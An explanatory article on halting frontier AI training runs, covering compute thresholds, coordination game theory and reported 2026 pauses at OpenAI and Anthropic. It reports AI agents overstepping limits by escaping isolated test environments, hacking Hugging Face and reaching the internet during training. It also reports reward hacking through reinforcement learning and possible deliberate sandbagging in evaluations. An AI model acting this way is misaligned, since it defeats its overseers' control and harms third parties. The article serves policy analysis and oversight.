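# Voluntary, coordinated and mandatory ways to halt advanced AI training runs

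## What does it mean to halt a training run?

A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. Large numbers of specialised chips process data for weeks or months, while the training program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Halting a run means stopping that computation, either for a fixed time or until someone shows that stated conditions are met. People also call a short or temporary halt a pause.

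Halts mainly concern frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. In 2026 two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped or postponed part of their own training for safety reasons. A company can decide to stop on its own, several companies or states can agree to stop together, or a public authority can order a stop. In each case, whoever decides on the halt first has to specify what it covers.

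### The stages of training

Work on a frontier model begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, code and images. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge but little ability to complete tasks. That ability comes largely from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to favour what scored well. The developer tests the model during and after both stages to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Staff usually use the model internally before the company releases it to customers, often to write code and run experiments for the next model. Running a finished model for staff or customers, called inference, does not change its weights.

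These stages overlap. A developer can sell one model, run reinforcement learning on a second and pretrain a third in the same week, so "stop training" can mean several things. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run and reinforcement learning on its newest models but continued smaller training runs and evaluations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that in September the company also stopped evaluations and tool-using inference for its most capable models. Anthropic delayed only the pretraining of its next model, and customers kept access to existing ones (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

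How much time a halt gains depends heavily on which stage it covers. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) models Anthropic's six-week delay and finds that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research and development continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect, and the figure is one group's projection. The mechanism is still plausible, because researchers who keep experimenting on smaller runs have better methods ready when the large run starts.

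*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, describes a complete halt. It would be a mandatory pause in which companies may use their chips only to serve outside customers. The data centres stay on and companies keep earning revenue, but nobody trains a frontier model. Even this pause would not stop all progress, because companies could generate training data in advance and store it for later, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run the models they have.

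### Pacing, release delays and bans

Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping training altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." The AI Futures Project uses the word more broadly, treating a halt as the extreme setting of a pacing rule. One of its proposals would reserve 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The government could turn this rule into a halt by raising the customers' share to 100%.

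A release delay does not stop training. The developer can finish the model and withhold it from customers, but staff can still use it and thieves can still steal its weights. The delay therefore guards against misuse by customers but does little to stop a model from causing harm while it is used inside the company. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test, and one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Amodei has proposed a partial remedy, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Training could still continue during that period.

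A halt differs from a permanent ban in having a restart condition, which sets out what a developer must show before training may resume. OpenAI said in September that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that OpenAI itself judges (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Other proposals differ mostly in how the halt ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post reviewing a 2023 debate among researchers and campaigners, distinguishes a simple pause of six months or so from a "surgical" pause, which would start just before AI becomes dangerous and last as long as the leading developers' head start allows. A "regulatory" pause would last until a competent agency exists, and a total stop would have no planned end. One participant, Matthew Barnett, objected that these categories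 may not remain distinct in practice, pointing to supposedly temporary moratoria, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, that became permanent.

### Voluntary, coordinated and mandatory halts

Four questions define the three forms of halt.

| | Voluntary halt | Coordinated halt | Mandatory halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | One developer | Several developers or states together | A public authority |
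| Whom does it bind? | That developer | Those that have joined | Everyone the law or order covers, willing or not |
| What does a breach cost? | Reputation and the trust of staff and customers, but no legal penalty | Whatever the parties agreed, and the risk that the others resume too | A penalty under the law, such as a fine or the loss of a licence |
| Who can end it? | The developer alone | The parties, on the terms they agreed; one that walks out may end it for all | The authority, the legislature or a court |

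A company's written promise to stop is still voluntary as long as the company can rewrite it. A halt is coordinated when each company stops because it relies on the others to stop too, so two companies that stop in the same week for separate reasons have not coordinated. Fudan University, summarising one report, describes a coordinated pause as laboratories in several countries suspending work at the same time, on the condition that outsiders can effectively check who is complying. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, placed his company between voluntary and coordinated halts. He wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

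These forms can be combined. A treaty is coordinated between the states that sign it and mandatory for the companies under them. A company that trains in secret faces a penalty from its own government, but a government that allows this faces only what the other signatories are willing to do, which may be no more than resuming their own training. The four questions therefore have separate answers for states and for companies, and a treaty can be strict for one and weak for the other. A voluntary step can also become mandatory. Amodei committed Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside a developer with access like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of its rivals.

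### Compute thresholds

A single company can tell its engineers which job to stop, but an agreement or a law has to describe the runs it covers in general terms. It usually does this with a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a basic calculation such as multiplying two numbers. The total work in a run is given in FLOP, and chip speed in FLOP per second.

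In this example, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. The run uses 40% of the chips' capacity because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

- Effective speed: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second
- Time to the threshold: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The same cluster passes 10^25 FLOP in just under three days. With a tenth of the chips, reaching 10^26 FLOP takes more than nine months. An authority that relies on quarterly reports to decide whether to stop a run could learn of the 29-day run after it has finished.

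Both figures come from existing or former rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives 10^26 FLOP as the threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, and 10^25 as the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Passing either threshold triggered duties such as reporting, but not an order to stop. Proposals for international agreements do include prohibitions. Those covered in the survey *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) start at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, which the cluster above would take between seven hours and 290 days to reach.

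*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use compute as a stand-in for danger, which they cannot observe directly. A developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use before training starts, so regulators can require an audit in advance without burdening smaller developers.

Over time, however, a fixed threshold can come to cover routine training runs while missing dangerous ones. The computation used in frontier runs has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that pace it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold that once covered only the leading developers soon covers routine work. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so dangerous models become possible below the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that advanced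 models must still need large, monitored clusters, and that whatever people can train below the threshold must remain harmless. Distributed training, which spreads one run over many small sites, threatens the first condition, and better algorithms threaten the second.

A rule based on a compute threshold must also specify which computation counts. A developer can make a finished model much more capable with relatively little reinforcement learning. If the rule counts only new computation, that run stays below the threshold. One of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* therefore sets a separate, lower limit for training after pretraining, 10^23 FLOP compared with 10^24 for the total. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early on that developers were turning to longer "reasoning" when models are used, which rules based on the scale of pretraining may overlook.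 *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing regime it examined bases its duties on training compute and none on inference. It concludes that thresholds work as a first screen for potentially dangerous models but cannot govern what happens after training.

### Other ways to define a covered run

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compared the measures that could trigger a pause and chose compute. One contributor belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, but the comparison is also useful to readers who don't share that aim.

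Capability tests could trigger a halt instead of compute, since capability is what people fear. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject them as the main trigger because a test finds only the dangers its designers thought of. Part of the training also has to happen before there is anything to test. The AI Futures Project expects that some developers might make their models underperform on purpose, although it thinks auditors could detect this. Still, capability tests have already helped to slow a developer down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites, among the reasons for its August measures, preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale. The objection of Al Ramiah and colleagues holds against using tests as the only trigger, but it is weaker against using them alongside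 compute.

Cluster size measures how fast the hardware can compute rather than how much computation a training run uses. The Biden order used this measure when it required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded 10^20 FLOP per second and had fast internal networking. The 100,000 chips in the example are exactly at that threshold. Inspectors can find a large building more easily than they can audit a computation, but the size of a cluster does not show what it is doing. A data centre that serves customers during a halt may look the same as one that is breaking it, and a developer can stay below the threshold by training for longer on a smaller cluster or by using several smaller sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues also considered how fast chips read from memory and how fast they exchange data with one another, which both help to show whether a cluster could train a large model. They recommend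 these measures only for secondary checks, because the measures are complex and vary too much between systems to give a clear threshold.

Spending has the advantage that accountants already record it, but prices change. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, the run in the example costs about $139 million. If that price halved, training an identical model would cost half as much. A company that owns its chips, or a state laboratory that doesn't pay market prices, can also report almost any figure.

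To keep a compute threshold up to date, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less computation than its predecessors needed. The threshold would then depend partly on imprecise tests, which they in effect concede by asking for a substantial safety margin. Most risks rise gradually, while a threshold is a sharp line, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out, so any metric is a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

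### Why halt at all?

The main argument for being able to halt training is that a halt would provide more time to make AI safer. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed in July 2026 by more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers, states that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). Amodei considers time far more valuable now than in 2023, when an open letter asked for a six-month pause. Models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models show such problems, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

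Yet *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states might then build the technology first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. Opponents of a halt in the 2023 debate also warned of overhang. Chips keep improving during a halt, so developers may make one large jump when it ends, which is harder to manage than gradual progress. This objection is strongest against a halt that stops training but not chip production.

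Much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of how long safety work will take. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a year or two of slower progress is enough, careful pacing within the United States may reduce the risk considerably. Lifland believes that very low risk requires many years, far more than the lead allows, and so wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China during the pause. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

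Amodei and Lifland do agree that the government should be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. An American halt would probably need President Donald Trump's support. According to Condon, Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes" while it led China.

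## What happens when one company stops on its own?

The best-known request to stop training came from outside the companies. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

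No leading developer stopped. In April 2023, Altman said OpenAI was not yet training a successor to GPT-4, but he did not commit the company to a pause. Musk launched a new developer, xAI, within months. The signatories had set no compute threshold, so a company that wanted to comply would have had to guess which of its training runs the pause covered.

Over the next year or so, the companies made conditional promises instead. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company listed capabilities it considered dangerous and described what it would do if a model reached them, which could include stopping. The halts of 2026 show how companies behave when they have to decide whether to stop.

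### OpenAI's first pause, July and August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models, running as agents that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, got out of their isolated environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. It connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

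Shutting everything down took nine more days. On 20 July staff ended the test and cut research work off from the internet. By 23 July they reported shutting down all work using the family of research models involved, and they locked down the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference on the main research model and on models derived from it. Staff then found another saved version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

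OpenAI's account of its response does not mention the shutdown mechanism failure that some press coverage reported, so that claim is unconfirmed. The account does describe a misjudgement three weeks earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd activity. The staff on call traced it to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised server offline. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way out. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It could have stopped the test in June, but the staff on call seem to have had no clear rule for when to do so.

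Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). For two weeks from late July, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It slowed the model's release and voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

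OpenAI restarted the work gradually, with staff deciding for each workload whether it could safely resume. They moved safety and alignment research into the new, more secure environments first. Alignment research aims to make models behave as their developers intend. On 18 August the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before starting it. The company named no required test score or start date.

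In the meantime, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended automated monitoring to far more of its training and testing. If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computation it covers.

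### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic also stopped some training that summer, but the public learned of it only afterwards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

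Both companies traced the problem partly to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to get a high score in ways its trainers did not intend. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and arranged for METR, an independent evaluation group, to review the incidents.

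Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but were ad hoc, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI had to stop again less than three weeks later.

### OpenAI's second pause, September 2026

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent working on a search task during training found a way to send queries to a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. The incident did far less damage than the Hugging Face intrusion, but it undermined OpenAI's argument that the training was safe. That argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to the company's report, as quoted by IANS. The first assumption was false. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*,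 concluded that the August improvements had not been enough.

OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then halted all training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, a wider stop than in July. Its statement did not cover less capable models. The restart condition was also more specific than in August. OpenAI would have to confirm that it had closed the gap and do further red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses.

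OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, now with no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's own report dates the incident to 20 September (the Reuters story KSL carried gives 2 September), and the company announced the wider halt on 25 September, so the halt lasted between six and eleven days.

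OpenAI both set the restart condition and judged whether it had met it. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Their findings show that closing a known gap is a much easier condition to meet than confirming that no serious gaps remain. They do not prove that OpenAI restarted too early, since the company was still looking for such flaws and the new ones may have been minor. Condon reported that OpenAI itself expects to have to "hit pause" again.

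### Anthropic delays its next model

No incident prompted Anthropic's second halt. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than the company had reached. Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

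According to Rojas, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and other safety work. Over six weeks, 100 people do about 12 person-years of work, most of which would otherwise have gone into making models more capable. Other research and development continued. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days before the announcement, so it had also just become answerable to public shareholders (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

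Anthropic could extend its delay after reviewing its progress in January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that he could do so "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January," which again leaves the company to judge its own progress.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might just have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would expose a sham. That offers some protection, but only if someone inside is willing to speak.

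Anthropic also adopted a shorter version of the waiting period Amodei has proposed. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that it lasts 14 days and applies to each new model that "advances the frontier". Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models.

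### What the companies have promised

In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios reported that the company withdrew this commitment in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

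Anthropic's new policy still provides for limited delays. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a piece built around a fictional crisis at the company, quotes an appendix under which Anthropic will "delay AI development and deployment as needed". The delay lasts until the company has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it has used up its lead. In the fictional case, Anthropic is losing perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day and has a two-month lead. The clause would therefore require a halt of at most two months, however dangerous the model still looked. A six-week delay would use up about 70% of the lead.

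OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model at the "High" level of danger. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate ones. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger.

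In August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, the framework's stricter level, and applied its strictest security rules. This led to a partial halt: some Astra training met the rules and continued, while a significant number of other workloads waited. OpenAI then announced that it would revise the framework because it needed a broader approach that covered training as well as release.

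Google DeepMind's wording was looser from the start. Its 2024 framework stated that a response plan *may* involve putting further development on hold if the available safeguards were insufficient. In the February 2025 version, the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. That September, it extended the framework to models that might resist human control and to some large-scale uses inside the company.

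By early 2026, all three companies had tied their restraint to what their rivals do. This is understandable for each company, since one that stops alone may lose its position and gain little safety. But under these clauses, a single careless developer could loosen all three companies' commitments, even if each had been willing to stop.

The frameworks also had little to do with when the companies stopped. They were written with the expectation that a capability test would lead to a halt. But both of OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's summer pause followed incidents, and Anthropic's delay followed a decision to raise its own standard. A capability finding contributed only to OpenAI's caution in August, after the first pause had begun. A company that wants a reliable trigger would have to include incidents in it and tell junior staff what to do when they see one.

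### How much time does a lone halt gain?

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that Anthropic's 42-day delay makes a given level of AI capability arrive two to three days later, which is about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. The project models how AI research speeds up as AI systems take over more of it, and estimates how much later given capabilities arrive under a policy. Because many inputs are uncertain, the model produces a wide range of results, and the median is the middle one.

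The delay gains so little because it affects only one stage of one AI model's development while other research continues. The estimate depends on the model used to calculate it, but it would be far off only if pretraining limited progress much more than the project assumes.

Lifland finds that the waiting period delays progress considerably more than a late start to pretraining does. A late start happens once, but the wait recurs with every new frontier model and slows the process that produces the next one. If Anthropic's 14 days applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, they would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to consider would delay the automation of research by about two months and that of white-collar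 work by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls this scenario generous because it assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

These figures measure only how much later dangerous models arrive, not what Anthropic does with the time. If the extra security work prevents a thief from copying the new model's weights, the delay will have been worth far more than three days, because a thief with the weights would have the finished model. If the 100 employees find nothing useful, a longer delay that also produced nothing useful would not have helped much either. OpenAI's first pause gives reason for caution, since two weeks of intensive work still left a hole that an agent found in September.

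### Would only careful companies stop?

The most common objection to a lone halt is that the companies willing to stop are the ones people would most want to stay in the lead. According to Fudan University's summary of a proposal for a joint pause, a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially and does not achieve its wider safety aims. Axios compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone stopped.

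Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with a numerical version of this reasoning. In the example, there is an 80% chance that things go well if the careful company leads and a 60% chance if a rival does. If a lone halt only gives the rival the lead, it lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

The answer changes if one company's halt may persuade other companies to stop too. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a good outcome rises to 95% if everyone stops, and let *q* be the probability that the others follow.

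- Continuing: 80%
- Stopping: 95% × *q* + 60% × (1 − *q*)
- The two are equal when *q* = 20 ÷ 35, or about 57%

With these numbers, stopping alone makes sense only if the others are more likely than not to follow. That threshold depends heavily on the inputs, and it is much lower for someone who sees little difference between the companies. If the figure for a rival's lead were 75%, a 25% chance that the others follow would be enough.

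Another assumption in the calculation is that a company that stops loses its lead for good. Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but a company that is three months ahead could stop for that long and still be in front. The leader therefore loses the least by stopping alone, though it loses more with every week.

If one company stops, others might follow. Amodei believes that good practice spreads between companies through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence. Anthropic and OpenAI paused within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026, and Nolan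 saw them competing to appear more attentive to safety. These pauses are weak evidence for Amodei's view, because each company had its own reason to pause after recent alarming incidents.

Developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The AI Futures Project points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would too, because they would have less capable models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. This argument works well if all the leading companies slow down together, but if only one does, its imitators can learn from the next-best model, which may be only a few months behind.

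Amodei does allow for stopping alone in some cases. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A company convinced of that would have no reason to protect its lead, but other companies could still continue after it stopped.

### Would progress catch up afterwards?

The overhang argument predicts that chips and ideas pile up during a halt and cause a jump in capabilities afterwards, with the possible size of the jump depending on the length of the halt. If the computation used in frontier runs doubles every six months, a company that delays a run by six weeks and keeps adding chips at that rate could start it with about 17% more computation. After six months it could use twice as much, and after a year four times as much. Chips added during halts as short as those of 2026 would therefore contribute little to a jump. Ideas make up for a delay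 faster than chips do. The AI Futures Project estimates that research continuing during Anthropic's delay makes up nearly all the lost time.

A halt by one company also lacks the surprise that makes an overhang dangerous, because rivals keep releasing models and the world has already seen comparable systems by the time the company restarts. The overhang argument is stronger against a long halt that binds everyone.

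One commenter on the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* agreed that progress would probably be faster after a temporary stop if all limits then disappeared, but objected that nobody was proposing to remove them. OpenAI's September pause supports this objection, since training resumed under stricter rules than before. The clause in Anthropic's policy about using up its lead is a harder case, because it allows a delay to end while the danger remains.

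The essay also argues that alignment research can hardly flourish without work on capabilities, because researchers need advanced models to study. It cites the years before OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general system to examine and relied mostly on theory and toy experiments. This argument has aged less well, because researchers now have such models and would still have them if the next training run were stopped.

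The objection does apply to a halt that is too broad. In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, so its researchers could keep learning. In September, it also stopped evaluating its most capable models. That was prudent while the test environment was insecure, but meanwhile staff could not test whether those models had become safer.

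## Can rival companies agree to stop together?

If rival companies all stopped training at the same time, none would lose ground to the others, which is the main drawback of stopping alone. Such an agreement would be hard to keep, because each company does best if the others stop while it carries on, and each knows that the others face the same temptation. By early December 2026, several developers had called for coordination, but none had announced an agreement to stop.

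### Why each company keeps going

A simple game shows the problem. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to stop or continue training. The numbers are illustrative and measure how much each company values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If company B stops training, company A gets a payoff of 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by stopping. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both stopped. Promising to stop doesn't change the result, because there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

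Now suppose a company that continues training pays a penalty *F* if it is caught, which happens with probability *p*. The expected penalty is *pF*.

- If the rival stops, continuing is worth 4 − *pF* and stopping is worth 3. Stopping is better when *pF* is more than 1.
- If the rival continues, continuing is worth 2 − *pF* and stopping is worth 0. Stopping is better when *pF* is more than 2.

If *pF* is above 2, a company should stop whatever its rival does. If it is between 1 and 2, the agreement holds only while each company expects the other to comply. For example, if *pF* is 1.5, company A should stop only if it thinks company B is more than 50% likely to stop. A rumour of cheating could therefore end the halt even if nobody had cheated.

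Penalties must be very large when detection is poor. If inspectors catch nine violations in ten, a penalty of just over 2.2 makes stopping the best choice in every case. If they catch one in four, the penalty has to exceed 8, twice what a company gains by racing alone.

Trust is harder to sustain with more companies. Suppose there are five, and one racing rival does as much damage to a company that stops as four would. If each rival is 80% likely to comply, independently of the others, the chance that all four comply is only 41%. That is too low when *pF* is 1.5, although the same penalty could have made two companies comply.

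The model also leaves out time. Companies that face the same choice repeatedly can punish a cheat by refusing to stop in later rounds. In this game, a company that cheats gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so the threat is enough to deter cheating if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. The threat works only if the others find out before the cheat has gained a decisive lead. A company that expects AI to speed up AI development may think it can gain that lead in one round.

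People also disagree about the payoffs. A lone racer gets 4 only if it can control what it builds. If an uncontrolled model would ruin its maker along with everyone else, racing alone might be worth less than stopping, and a company that believed this would need no penalty to make it stop. The payoffs also leave out the public, which bears much of the risk. They don't show that the leader and a company trying to catch up want different things from a halt, since a halt preserves the leader's advantage unless the others use the time to close the gap.

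### The "Coordinated Pausing" scheme

*Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, sets out a five-step scheme for developers to stop together. Dangerous test results would trigger the halt.

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
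2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models. The developer also withholds them from customers, restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds safeguards. Other developers strengthen their own safeguards where appropriate.
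5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold. This might be higher than the threshold that triggered the halt, so that the model has to pass harder and more varied tests.

Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they do not define what counts as failing, or how alike two models must be to count as similar. The second gap matters most in step 3. A rival with a strong incentive to continue could argue that its model has a different design or used different training data, and nobody could show that it was breaking the agreement.

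Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who enforces it.

| | Voluntary pausing | Pausing agreement | Mutual auditor | Required pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes developers stop? | Public pressure | A contract between them | Contracts with the same auditor | The law |
| Who checks? | Whistleblowers and the public | The other developers | The auditor | A regulator |
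| What does a breach cost? | Reputation | A contractual penalty | Damages for breaking the contract | A fine |
| Who decides on the restart? | Each developer | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start, but Alaga and Schuett like it least. The expected penalty for failing to pause depends on public attention, which may fade, and developers can choose tests that their models will pass. A pausing agreement adds a contractual penalty, but courts in many countries rarely force a company to do what it promised. A developer could simply pay the penalty and continue training, so Alaga and Schuett suggest making it large and tying it to revenue. They also warn that such a contract may breach competition law.

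Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising, as a compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. One auditor would test every participant's models by the same standards, tell the other participants when a company's model failed, and decide when work could resume. It would detect more violations than rivals watching from outside, and the companies wouldn't have to discuss their plans with each other. The obstacle is that each company would have to let an outsider make a decision that could cost it billions of dollars. In the long run, Alaga and Schuett want the law to require pauses, but they expect legislation to take time.

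Developers could also abuse a common trigger. A leading developer could start a halt dishonestly to hold its rivals back. If several auditors shared the work, a developer that had fallen behind might want one of them to start a halt so it could catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers, since faking a dangerous result would probably take several teams.

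Alaga and Schuett thought it unlikely that a pause would help China catch up, partly because they expected pauses to be short and Chinese companies to have less incentive to build frontier models. The second reason is much less convincing now that Amodei thinks the American lead is short. They also admit that they had no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits, because nobody had tried it.

### Which parts exist today?

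The leading developers already test their own models for dangerous capabilities and bring in outside evaluators. The US government may also see models early. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to submit them for a voluntary review, and the administration cut the review period from 90 days to 30 before President Trump signed it, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

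Companies have also stopped individually and investigated what went wrong, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer. Incidents prompted those halts, so the scheme would need to be triggered by incidents as well as failed tests.

Step 3 of the scheme is missing. When OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, its rivals learned what they would have learned under the scheme, but none had a duty to stop training similar models. Anthropic's pause that summer followed incidents with its own models. The restart step is also missing, because each company decided for itself when to resume.

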